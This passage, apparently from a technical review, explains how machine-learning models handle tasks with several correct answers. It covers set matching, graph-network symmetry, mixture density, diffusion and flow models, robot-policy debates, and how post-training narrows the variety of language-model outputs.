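Sets pose a different problem because they have no order, but a network must output their items in some order. Suppose a model must locate two people in a corridor, 2 and 8 metres from the door. The label lists them as (2, 8) and the model returns (8, 2). This answer is right, but a squared loss that compares the lists position by position gives 36 + 36 = 72. The answer (5, 5) is wrong about both people, but its loss is only 18. If the labels list people in random order, the model will learn to predict (5, 5), by the same averaging that straightened the robot arm.

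The usual remedy is to match outputs to targets before scoring them. For outputs $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n$ and targets $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the loss becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_{\pi(i)},\hat y_i\big),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing them. The answer (8, 2) now has a loss of zero, while (5, 5) still has a loss of 18. Ten items can be paired in 3.6 million ways, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all, in a number of steps that grows roughly with $n^3$. When the number of items varies, the network can have spare outputs that it learns to label "nothing here".

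Sorting the labels takes less computation and works well for distances along a corridor, but it works less well in two dimensions. If the label lists people from left to right and two of them have almost the same horizontal position, a small step by one can swap their order in the label. The target then jumps although the scene has barely changed.

Matching makes the order irrelevant, but it doesn't help when different sets are correct. If a planner can build two fire stations either at kilometres 1 and 6 or at kilometres 4 and 9, a model trained on both plans with matching and squared loss will still predict locations between the two.

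### Why identical items get identical outputs

Some networks ignore the order of their inputs by design. In a graph network, for example, every node updates its numbers from its neighbours' numbers by the same rule. Renumbering the nodes therefore renumbers the outputs in the same way, so $f(\pi x)=\pi f(x)$ for a network $f$, an input $x$ and any renumbering $\pi$. This is usually an advantage, because the network doesn't have to learn that the numbering is irrelevant.

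It becomes an obstacle when identical nodes need different outputs. Suppose a graph has two identical nodes joined by a line, and the task is to colour them red and blue so that neighbours differ. Swapping the nodes leaves the input unchanged, so $\pi x=x$. It follows that

$$f(x)=f(\pi x)=\pi f(x),$$

so swapping the two outputs must leave them unchanged too. The network has to give both nodes the same colour, whatever its weights are. At best, it can give each node a 50% probability of being red, and independent draws then fail half the time, as with the two digits. The same applies to two equally qualified nurses who can't both work on Monday night, if a network of this kind plans their rota.

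One way to break the tie is to give each node a random number as an extra input. The network can then learn to colour the node with the larger number red. If the program picks whole numbers from 1 to 100, the two nodes get the same number only 1% of the time.

When random numbers are used to break ties between nodes, the loss must accept either colouring. If the labels contain one colouring chosen without regard to those numbers, the numbers don't help predict the label, and the network again learns to predict 50% for each node. Random tie-breaking also makes the output vary between runs, which may be a problem for a rota that a manager has to reproduce. Fixed node numbers avoid this variation, but the network then has to learn that the numbering is arbitrary. A language model that reads the nodes as a list doesn't need added numbers to distinguish them, because their positions in the list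 already differ.

### Predicting parts in sequence or all together

Predicting the parts one after another works for any joint distribution, because

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

A model can make the parts of an output fit together by producing them one at a time, basing each on the earlier ones. For example, if 01 is the only right answer that starts with 0, a model that has chosen 0 as the first digit can give a probability of 100% to 1 as the second. This takes one pass per part, and the passes can't run at the same time. An early mistake also becomes part of the input for everything after it. In a schedule, a sensible first assignment may leave no machine free for the last job, so the program may need to go back and change that first assignment.

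Another approach keeps the single pass but adds a layer that gives probabilities to whole combinations of tokens. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) combines a transformer with such a layer. According to Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Couple*, earlier versions of this layer used the same parameters to link tokens in every text. They trained the network and the layer together and made the links depend on the text. At equal accuracy, their version of Dream was 4.0 times as fast on the MBPP programming problems. The method needs extra training, and the layer must be simple enough for a computer to add up the probabilities of all combinations exactly.

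### Repeated refinement

A model can also produce a complete draft quickly and then correct it. Ren and colleagues trained LLaDA to replace, delete or insert tokens based on its whole draft. This raised its score by 33.6 points on school mathematics and 11.6 points on HumanEval when it used one-eighth of the usual number of steps.

Corrections can clash in the same way as first guesses if the model makes them all at once. Suppose two digits must differ, the draft is 00, and each digit changes whenever it equals the other. Both digits change, which gives 11, and then both change back. If each digit instead changes with 50% probability when the two are equal, each round has a 50% chance of fixing a wrong pair. Starting from random digits, four rounds raise the success rate from 50% to 97%.

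The model must also be able to detect its own errors. Kang and colleagues tried two ready-made methods that turn doubtful tokens back into blanks, and neither noticeably improved results on the queue tasks. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports better results from training a 16-billion-parameter model on texts that contain wrong tokens as well as blanks. On four ParallelBench tasks with more varied answers, the model scored 62% when it could blank out and replace its own tokens, compared with 56% for the original model and 45% after ordinary training on the same data.

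Kawamura and colleagues let the model revise its predictions before any token is fixed. They fill each blank position with a blend of its most likely tokens, which the network takes as input in the next pass, so the predictions at different positions can influence one another. In the film-title example, this made "Harry Potter" the most likely answer without extra training.

### Letting a solver enforce the rules

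If someone can write down the rules exactly, a solver can enforce them. The model gives each possible value of each part a probability, and the solver looks for the valid output with the highest product of probabilities. For the ten switches, it turns on the one most likely to be on, or any one of those tied for most likely. For a ranking, it can use the same Hungarian algorithm that matches sets. For schedules, the search time grows exponentially with the number of jobs in the worst case.

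A valid output can still be poor. When Kotary and colleagues' network learned from inconsistent labels, its factory schedules were still too long after the repair step. The solver also enforces only the rules that someone has written down. Suppose a nurse should work either the first two or the last two of four nights, and both patterns are equally common in past rotas. Each night then has a probability of 50%. If the only written rule is that the nurse works exactly two nights, the solver scores all six possible pairs equally, including four that the hospital never uses.

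## Training and scoring a model when any of several answers will do

When inputs have several right answers, the best method depends on what the user needs. A robot reaching for a cup needs one set of joint angles that works. If a shelf might block its elbow, it needs all the solutions so it can choose one that avoids the shelf. A restaurant that plans staffing from simulated bookings needs the simulation to produce lunches and dinners in their real proportions. A model that gives answers in the right proportions can also meet the other two needs, because repeated draws will eventually produce every answer, but it is harder to train and check than a model that returns a single answer.

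### A rule that makes the answer unique

If one answer is enough, an analyst can often choose it by a rule and relabel the data. For the robot arm with two equal links, the mirror image of a solution $(a, b)$ is $(a+b, -b)$. The analyst can replace every training solution whose second angle is negative with its mirror image. Each hand position then has one label, and an ordinary network with squared loss can learn to predict that label.

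A badly chosen rule makes the network average the solutions again. Suppose the rule is to pick the solution whose first angle is closer to zero. When the hand crosses the line straight ahead of the arm, the chosen solution switches from one elbow direction to the other. The labels change abruptly there, so near the line the network predicts angles between the two solutions. Any fixed rule also discards alternatives that would help if, for example, a shelf were in the way.

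The rule can instead depend on a known solution. Wetzel (2026), in *Inverting Non-Injective Functions with Twin Neural Network Regression*, trains a network on pairs of examples with similar joint angles. The network receives both hand positions and one example's angles, and predicts how those angles must change to match the other example's. For a new target, the program finds the five examples with the closest hand positions and predicts a change from each. It then computes where each result would put the hand and keeps the one closest to the target.

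For a two-link arm with links of length 1, this gave a typical error of 0.004 in the hand's position. Using only the closest example gave 0.009, and copying that example's angles unchanged gave 0.053. An ordinary network that predicted the angles directly had an error of 0.230.

### A loss that counts only the closest right answer

Sometimes the data list several right answers $y_1,\dots,y_m$ for an input, and no simple rule picks one. Training can then count only the answer closest to the model's current prediction:

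$$\min_{j}\, L\big(y_j, f(x)\big).$$

A model that returns any of the listed answers has a loss of zero. Summing the loss over all of them would penalise the model for not returning the others.

In *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces*, Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues (2020) first tested an existing Sudoku network. It solved 96% of puzzles with one solution but fewer than 25% of puzzles with several. The network had trained only on puzzles with one solution, so this drop alone doesn't show that multiple solutions interfere with training.

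Their main experiment does show it. They trained networks on 20,000 Sudoku puzzles, half of which had several solutions, about 14 on average. The training data listed at most five per puzzle. The network predicted all the cells separately, so it could also mix parts of different solutions. The researchers ran similar tests on Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between some cells, and on placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. These are the shares of test puzzles with several solutions that the networks solved:

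| Training target | Sudoku | Futoshiki | Queens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every listed solution | 9% | 15% | 55% |
| One listed solution, picked at random | 14% | 14% | 61% |
| Only puzzles with a single solution | 66% | 19% | 67% |
| Closest listed solution | 77% | 70% | 77% |
| Solution chosen by a second network | 82% | 72% | 80% |

Discarding the puzzles with several solutions raised the Sudoku score from 9% to 66%, but choosing the target during training did better. Over all test puzzles, including those with one solution, its largest gain over the best of the first three methods was 21 percentage points, on Futoshiki.

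Training a model only on the right answer closest to its current output can leave it stuck with a poor solution. Nandwani and colleagues give an example with ten training examples and two possible answers, 0 and 1. Only 1 is right for the five examples at $x=1$ and the one at $x=-2$, while either answer is right for the four at $x=-1$. A model that always answered 1 would get every example right. But if the model starts by answering 0 for every negative $x$, then 0 is the closest right answer for the four examples at $x=-1$, so training reinforces it and the model never gets the example at $x=-2$ right.

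Their second network reduces this risk by giving every listed solution some chance of being the target. It takes the solutions and a recent prediction as input, and assigns each solution a probability $q_j$. The first network then trains on the weighted loss $\sum_j q_j L(y_j, f(x))$. The second network's reward is the number of cells in which the chosen solution matches the current prediction, so it tends to favour solutions that the first network can easily reach. This method improved on the closest-answer loss by only one to five points.

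### Later results on puzzles

Daimi's Sudoku network, which solved 98.8% of new puzzles, applied the closest-answer idea to each of its eight passes. Two other groups made larger changes to the task.

*Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict a puzzle's rules instead of its solution. For each pair of cells, the network predicts a penalty for every pair of digits, and an exact solver then finds the grid with the lowest total penalty. The training set was 100 of Nandwani's grids, each with one of its listed solutions picked at random. In all ten training runs, the system filled all 256 test grids correctly. Having several solutions doesn't disrupt training because they all obey the same rules. The solver can also use the learned rules to list every solution.

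The standard loss for such models failed completely. It trains the network to predict each cell from all the others, but in a finished grid the rest of the row is enough to determine a cell. The network could therefore predict cells without learning the rules for columns and boxes. Hiding ten random cells at a time solved this. The method still needs rules that limit pairs of parts and a solver fast enough for the task.

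In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) took a trained network that improves a draft answer step by step and, without retraining it, ran it many times in parallel with random noise added at each step. The network also estimates how likely each answer is to be correct, and the program returns the answer with the highest estimate. On queens puzzles with many solutions, this raised the success rate from 82.4% to 94.9% on 10 × 10 boards and from 48.1% to 75.5% on 16 × 16 boards.

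On a separate set of pencil puzzles, choosing answers with the learned estimate worked almost as well as using a perfect checker. With 100 runs per puzzle, at least one run was right for 96.0% of puzzles, and using the estimate to choose among the runs gave a right answer for 94.6%. Choosing the most frequent answer gave only 86.2%, because on hard puzzles most runs failed in the same way.

### Training against a checker

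For many tasks, a program can check an answer without knowing all the right ones. It takes far less work to check a completed Sudoku grid than to list every solution. Reinforcement learning can use this directly. If the checker returns $r(x,y)=1$ for a right answer $y$ and 0 for a wrong one, training increases

$$\sum_{y} p(y\mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

which is the probability of a right answer. An average of two right answers earns nothing if it is wrong. A model can earn the full reward by always giving the same right answer, so this method suits users who need only one.

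Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues proved in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) that a checker can be far more informative than examples of right answers. In a simplified version of one of their cases, each question has three possible answers, A, B and C. In one situation, A is always right, and so is either B or C, with no pattern to which one. In the other, B and C are always right and A is always wrong.

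Training examples that show only B or C as answers can look the same in two situations. In one, A is always wrong and B is always right. In the other, A is always right and B is right only half the time. The examples alone therefore don't determine whether A or B is the safe answer to a new question. Asking a checker once whether A is right resolves this, since A is always safe if the checker accepts it and B is always safe otherwise.

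Even when a model can learn from examples alone, it may need many more of them than it would with a checker. If each question has at most $\ell$ right answers, the number of examples needed for an error rate $\varepsilon$ can grow as fast as $1/\varepsilon^{\ell}$. With a checker, the number of checks needed for the same tasks grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$. With up to three right answers per question, halving the error rate can take eight times as many examples, but only about twice as many checks. These are worst cases, and ordinary tasks may be much easier.

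A pass-or-fail checker is of little help until the model produces its first right answer. A Sudoku puzzle with 50 empty cells has about $5\times10^{47}$ possible fillings, so random guesses will almost never pass. Developers can start by training on examples, or use a checker that gives partial credit, such as one that counts broken rules. Jore and Liu took the second approach with the networks they trained on energy. The model may also learn to break any rule that the checker leaves out.

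### Several candidates for each input

A user who needs alternatives can train a network with $K$ outputs, or candidates, and count only the best one:

$$\min_{k}\, L\big(y, f_k(x)\big).$$

This is the winner-takes-all loss, which *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (2024) describes as the basis of multiple choice learning, a family of methods for ambiguous tasks. Each training example needs only one right answer. The program computes all $K$ candidates and trains only the one closest to that answer. With two candidates for the restaurant, one can settle at one o'clock and the other at eight.

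If training updates only the candidate closest to the right answer, a candidate that is never closest doesn't learn. For example, if one candidate starts at 4 pm and the other at 3 am, the first is closer to both lunch and dinner, so it moves to their average, 4:30 pm, and the second stays at 3 am. A common remedy, annealing, lets every candidate learn from every example at first and gradually restricts training to the closest one. *Compote* (2026), a method for recommender systems, relates its own loss to this approach.

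If a model has too few candidates, it again averages some of the right answers. For example, if the right answers are 0, 1 and 10 and there are only two candidates, squared loss puts them at 0.5 and 10. If there are too many, some may be wrong for inputs that have fewer answers. Li, Qiu and Lui (2024), in *A deep neural network framework for dynamic multi-valued mapping estimation*, therefore add a classifier that gives each candidate a probability for each input, so that the program can drop unlikely ones. They apply the method to lung scans on which four experts sometimes marked different areas, among other data.

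### Mixture density networks

For answers in their natural proportions, the model has to predict a whole probability distribution. A mixture density network, the kind that Bishop used for the robot arm, builds it from several Gaussian bumps:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\,N\big(y;\ \mu_k(x),\,\sigma_k^2(x)\big).$$

For each input, the network outputs the weight $\pi_k$, centre $\mu_k$ and width $\sigma_k$ of every bump. Training lowers $-\log p(y\mid x)$, which moves probability towards the answers in the data. To get one answer, a program can take the centre of the bump with the largest weight, rather than the average of the whole mixture, which would straighten the arm again.

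Training can be unstable. If the centre of a bump falls exactly on a training answer, making the bump narrower raises the probability density there without limit, so developers usually set a minimum width. In several of Wetzel's nine experiments, the network needed manual tuning.

Mixtures also have trouble when the right answers form a continuous set. In one experiment, the task was to find a point on a half-sphere at a given height. All the points at that height form a circle. A mixture component that covers part of the circle has its centre inside the circle, where the height is wrong. The mixture density network had an error of 0.037, compared with 0.004 for copying the nearest known example.

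On the two-link arm, the mixture density network had an error of 0.011, close to the 0.009 of Wetzel's method with a single starting example. With noisy data, the network had the lower error, 0.013 against 0.019. Wetzel's method did best in all nine experiments only when it could compare several answers by computing where each one led. The same check might also improve the mixture density network's answers.

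### Latent-variable, diffusion and flow models

Other generative models turn random numbers into answers, so each draw can give a different one. They don't need a fixed number of bumps.

A latent-variable model computes $f(x,z)$, where $z$ is random. During training, a second network, the encoder, sees the right answer $y$ and chooses a distribution $q$ for $z$. The loss is the average over $q$ of

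$$L\big(y,f(x,z)\big)+\beta\,D\big(q(z\mid x,y),\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

When the model is in use, $y$ is unknown, so the program draws $z$ from $p(z\mid x)$ instead. The second term penalises the difference between the two distributions, which keeps these draws similar to those in training.

If $\beta$ is too large, the encoder stops telling the answers apart, and the model returns their average. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* derives an upper limit on $\beta$. A model that ignores $z$ has some loss $L_0$ and no penalty, so the best model's total loss is at most $L_0$. If training finds that model, its penalty $D$ is at most $L_0/\beta$. Telling $K$ equally common answers apart requires a penalty of at least $\ln K$, so the encoder cannot do it if $\beta$ is above $L_0/\ln K$. The paper concludes that the default $\beta$ of 10 in ACT, a method for training robots,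 probably leads to a single action.

A flow model moves random noise towards an answer in small steps:

1. During training, the program mixes a right answer $y$ with noise $z$ to get $I_t=ty+(1-t)z$, where $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. The network sees $I_t$, $t$ and the input, and learns to predict $y-z$ with squared loss.
3. To generate an answer, the program starts from fresh noise at $t=0$ and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction until $t=1$.

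Squared loss does little harm here, because the network averages only over answers that fit the current mixture. Suppose the right answers are −1 and 1. At the start, the mixture is pure noise, and the predicted direction points towards 0, midway between them. At $t=0.9$, a mixture of 0.8 could come from the answer 1 with noise of −1, or from the answer −1 with noise of 17. The second is practically impossible, so the predicted direction points towards 1. Diffusion models work similarly, usually by learning to predict the noise in a noisy answer and removing it step by step.

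These models can still produce answers that lie between the right ones, because the final answer changes continuously with the starting noise. If one starting value leads to the left of an obstacle and another to the right, some value between them may lead straight into it. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* tested this in four simulated navigation tasks. A flow model succeeded in 99% to 100% of attempts when there were two or four good routes. With 16 routes, it succeeded in only 41% to 47% of attempts, although it found at least 15 of the routes. Regression failed on every attempt in all four tasks.

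### The dispute over diffusion policies for robots

In robotics, a policy is a model that chooses a robot's next actions from its sensor readings. Developers often train policies on human demonstrations. The usual argument for diffusion and flow policies is that people do different things in the same situation, so regression would average actions that can't sensibly be averaged.

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) challenged this explanation by comparing regression with flow policies on 28 benchmarks, using the same architectures for both. The two did about equally well on most tasks. Flow policies led by more than 5% on only a handful, mainly those that required high precision, such as inserting one part into another. The researchers suspect that generative policies did better in earlier comparisons because they had better architectures.

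They also drew 64 actions from a flow policy for the same observation and had the robot carry out the average. The success rate fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T), from 0.99 to 0.97 on kitchen tasks and from 0.80 to 0.76 on hanging a tool. Averaging should have failed badly if the policy had learned several distinct actions.

Pan and colleagues attribute most of flow's advantage over regression to noise during training combined with repeated correction. Their own policy guesses an action, then feeds the guess back into the network to correct it. In training, the second step starts from a noisy version of the right action. Both steps use squared loss, so the policy isn't trained to reproduce a distribution. On the hardest of four sets of tasks in one benchmark, it succeeded in 82.2% of attempts, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. Adding only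 the noise or only the second step did not improve on regression.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the human demonstrations with ones from a policy that always acted the same way in the same situation. The flow policy's lead over regression fell from 20 percentage points to 8. The usual explanation, multiple valid actions, can't account for the remaining 8 points, but it may account for part of the other 12.

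Some tasks do have several valid actions. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* estimates their number by grouping the action sequences that follow similar observations. For sequences of 30 actions, the average estimate was between 1.0 and 1.23 on five standard simulated benchmarks, but 2.27 on a real task in which a surgical robot grasped tissue in one of two ways. Regression averaged the two ways and never succeeded. A latent-variable model that had collapsed to one of them succeeded 85% of the time, so the model did not need to learn both ways of grasping.

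Diffusion policies can collapse in this way too. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Push-T with the block turned 180° from its target, so that turning it either way was equally good. They mirrored the demonstrations so that both directions were equally common in every training batch. Even so, each of ten separately trained diffusion policies turned the block mostly one way, in 97.6% of runs on average. Eight of the ten never turned it the other way in 50 runs. The usual direction varied between policies, so it didn't come from the task itself.

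They attribute this to training that pairs each action with random noise, so that similar noisy inputs lead to different actions and the network learns a blurred response. A small accidental preference can then determine the direction taken in every run. To fix this, they use the Hungarian algorithm to pair the actions in each batch with nearby noise. The share of runs that took the preferred direction fell from 97.6% to 65%, with no loss of performance on Push-T. But on a task with four valid ways to turn an object, the success rate fell from 87% to 73%, partly because the policy now sometimes used a way it had not learned well.

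This collapse weakens the averaging test. If a policy has learned only one action, averaging its samples does no harm, even if the demonstrations contain two. The test therefore measures variety in the policy's samples, not in the demonstrations. Regression's nearly equal performance is stronger evidence, because it shows that most of these benchmarks can be solved without a generative model.

Before choosing a generative model, an analyst should measure how often an input has several valid answers and try regression with the same architecture. Pan and colleagues' flow policies needed nine passes through the network per prediction, while regression needs one. If few inputs have several valid answers, or the average of those answers is also acceptable, regression is probably enough. Otherwise, the analyst should draw many answers from the generative model for the same input to check that they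 vary, because balanced training data don't guarantee varied output.

### Scoring the answers

When several answers are right, comparing the output with one reference answer gives misleading scores. If a puzzle has ten solutions, a perfect solver that picks one at random will match the reference only 10% of the time. Nandwani and colleagues instead marked any grid that obeyed all the rules as correct, and gave no credit for partly correct grids. For the robot arm, Wetzel computed where the predicted angles would put the hand and measured its distance from the target.

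Some tasks have answers that are hard to check. In protein design, a model proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into a given shape, and testing it takes laboratory work. Defresne and colleagues therefore measured how much of the natural sequence their model reproduced, and found 48.4% for a typical protein. They note that two proteins usually have the same shape if more than 30% of their sequences match, so 100% isn't a realistic goal. A good new design could also score low on this measure because it differs from the natural sequence.

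A validity score can't reveal collapse, because a model that always gives the same right answer scores perfectly. If the user needs alternatives, the test should also measure what share of the known right answers the model finds in a fixed number of draws. That number has to be large enough for a good model to find them all. If there are four equally common answers, even a perfect model needs about 8 draws on average to produce all four, and with ten it needs about 29.

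Finding more answers is useful only if most of the outputs are valid. Some tests measure the distance from each reference answer to the nearest of a model's many outputs. A model can score well on such a test by scattering its outputs widely, so the score should be reported with the share of those outputs that are valid.

For natural proportions, Zhang and colleagues use the total variation distance,

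$$\frac12\sum_{m}\left|\hat p_m-p_m\right|,$$

where $\hat p_m$ is how often the model gives answer $m$ and $p_m$ is how often it should. With two equally common answers, the distance is 0 for a perfect balance and 50% for complete collapse. On Push-T, it was 47.6% for the ordinary diffusion policy and 15% with the new pairing. Chance alone makes the distance larger than zero. In 50 runs, a policy that chose between the two directions by tossing a fair coin would have an average distance of about 6%.

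## Language models and questions with many acceptable answers

### Why next-token training need not average

Suppose the restaurant uses a language model to write its suggested table times. Half of its past bookings say "one o'clock" and half say "eight o'clock". The training loss is lowest when the model gives "one" and "eight" a probability of 50% each as the first word. A program then draws one of the two and the model continues from it, so the guest reads "one o'clock" or "eight o'clock" and never "half past four". (Models that fill in several tokens at once lose part of this advantage.)

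The training text doesn't have to list every right answer to each prompt. In *Multiplicity is an Inevitable and Inherent Challenge in Multimodal Learning*, Chun and Russakovsky (2026) argue that training on a single reference answer suppresses the other right ones. That happens if the model memorises the reference answer, but if similar prompts recur with different right answers, the model can learn how common each one is. The bigger danger is that one or two writers supply all the reference answers.

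A base model is one that has had only this first stage of training. Its answers vary, but many are wrong or ignore the request. Up to three more stages follow: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of answers with the better one marked, and reinforcement learning. Each can narrow the range of answers.

### Raters prefer typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for a cause of this narrowing in the human ratings that developers use to train models. In a public dataset, they found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that people had rated equally correct. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. Some of this preference may reflect real quality, since a predictable answer can also be clearer.

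They write the reward as $r(y)+\alpha\log p_0(y)$, where $r(y)$ is how good answer $y$ really is, $p_0(y)$ is its probability under the base model, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Standard preference training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has moved from the base model. The best possible model then gives each answer a probability proportional to

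$$p_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose two answers are equally good and the base model gives them 60% and 40%. The second factor is the same for both, so only the first affects the split. If $\alpha$ is 0, the split stays at 60/40. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the odds rise from 1.5 to $1.5^2$, and the split becomes 69/31. If $\alpha$ is ten times $\beta$, the odds are $1.5^{11}$, or about 86, and the split is 99/1. This assumes training reaches the exact optimum, which real training may not.

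### Rewarding correctness can have the same effect

A checker that only marks answers right or wrong has no taste for typical text. Even so, training against it can favour whichever right answer is already more common. Suppose a model gives right answer A 30% of the time, right answer B 20%, and a wrong answer 50%. Each answer has a score, and the program turns scores into probabilities in the same way as attention weights. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for the wrong one, a small gradient step changes the score of answer $i$ in proportion to

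$$p_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $p_i$ is its probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward, here 0.5. The changes are +0.15 for A, +0.10 for B and −0.25 for the wrong answer. A gains more than B only because the model already gives it more often.

If training continues until the wrong answer is down to 1%, A has 82% and B has 17%. When the wrong answer reaches 0.01%, the split between A and B is 97/3. The calculation assumes very small steps, a separate score for each answer and no penalty for moving away from the base model. With such a penalty, the optimum is again 60/40 between A and B. In a real network, answers share weights, and chance differences in which answers the program samples can also change the split.

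### Which stage narrows the answers most

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this on Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters whose developers published a version after every training stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and computed how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

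| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both full versions, the largest loss came from fine-tuning, before any rater or reward was involved. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. Think's example answers came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from more sources. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes a similar case, in which researchers traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

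The RL-Zero result is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning does not reduce variety. On school mathematics, these models got 49% to 61% of problems right at the first attempt, and the base model got 56%, so training may have preserved variety because it changed the models little. In the Instruct version, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on the same problems.

Other studies disagree about the cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, all of a model's answers meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of the questions in one test. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that model output can be more varied than the human text it should imitate, depending on the model and the dataset.

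### When narrowing does no harm

Some of the lost variety is in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct ones. On a set of programming problems, 38% of the loss remained when they counted only correct programs. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% remained, so the models had mostly lost acceptable answers on that test.

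Less varied answers can also be better. In story writing, the Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the base model's variety, but a language model acting as judge preferred their stories in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of its comparisons. Think is therefore the better choice for someone who wants one bedtime story, though a publisher who orders a thousand may find them much alike. The judge may also be biased towards typical text, as the raters are, which would exaggerate the gain in quality.

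### Similar answers from different models

Using several models doesn't necessarily restore the variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, and they report on 25 models in detail. To compare two answers, they converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computed a similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. For 79% of the requests, the average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models from the same company returned the same nine words.

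Their best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. They describe two visible groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,150 of the original project's answers and found a river in 90% of them and weaving in 3%. A river appeared in 81% of answers from 15 newer models. The answers had one dominant idea and many rare alternatives, so they were less varied than two equal groups would be. But time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tried in the 2026 paper.

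Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that Jiang and colleagues use the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1, as a reference point. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will score far higher even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for such pairs, with 20% to 32% of them above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' study, 61% of pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

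Neither study shows that models are less varied than people on these requests, because neither has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some answers from online workers but suspected that language models had written most of them. People, too, have compared time to a river since antiquity.

### Getting more of the answers out

One remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities. At temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example above, a temperature of 11 would turn the 99/1 split back into 60/40. But it would also raise a wrong answer from one in a million to about 15%. (Real programs apply the temperature to each token, not to whole answers.)

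Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied this trade-off on tasks where they could list every valid answer, such as naming a US state or writing random digits. They measure variety as

$$\frac{e^{H}}{|V|},$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid answers and $H$ is the entropy of the model's choice among them, using natural logarithms. With two valid answers, a 60/40 split scores 0.98 and a 99/1 split scores 0.53. As the temperature rose, much of the probability went to invalid answers instead of rare valid ones. The trade-off was worse for longer outputs. They prove that if each token's probability falls by a constant factor from one rank to the next, keeping nearly all answers valid can cost about half the remaining variety at every position that has a choice.

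Changing the request often works better. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five answers with their probabilities. A model asked to "tell me a joke about coffee" typically gives one very typical joke, while a request for five jokes typically produces a list of different ones. In creative writing, this method made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time, and it recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. When asked directly for a US state, models mostly named a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to how often each state occurs in a large collection of web text.

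When a program needs a random choice, it is safer to have the language model list the options and let a random-number generator pick one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when a prompt called for an even choice between options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls.

Rewording the prompt has a smaller effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid what most models would say, the share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, counting only answers the researchers could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the share of answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled.

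### How many valid answers a model covers

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 open models for as many valid answers as possible, up to 50 per question. For questions with a short fixed list, such as the countries of North America, the best model found 96.9% of the answers. For 1,000 open-ended requests from real users, the best score was 23.8%.

The second figure is the total quality of the model's distinct answers, divided by the total for 50 distinct answers of the highest quality. It doesn't mean that the model found a quarter of all valid answers, because nobody can list them all. In the test set, the best single model overall gave about 43 distinct answers out of 50. It would have scored about 85% if all of them had been of the highest quality, so quality lowered the score far more than repetition did. That model had only 1 billion parameters,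 and its answers were rated below those of a model picked at random.

Different models did best on different requests. Choosing the best model for each request in hindsight would have raised the score to 33.0%. Liu and colleagues trained a small program to make this choice in advance, and it reached 26.3%.

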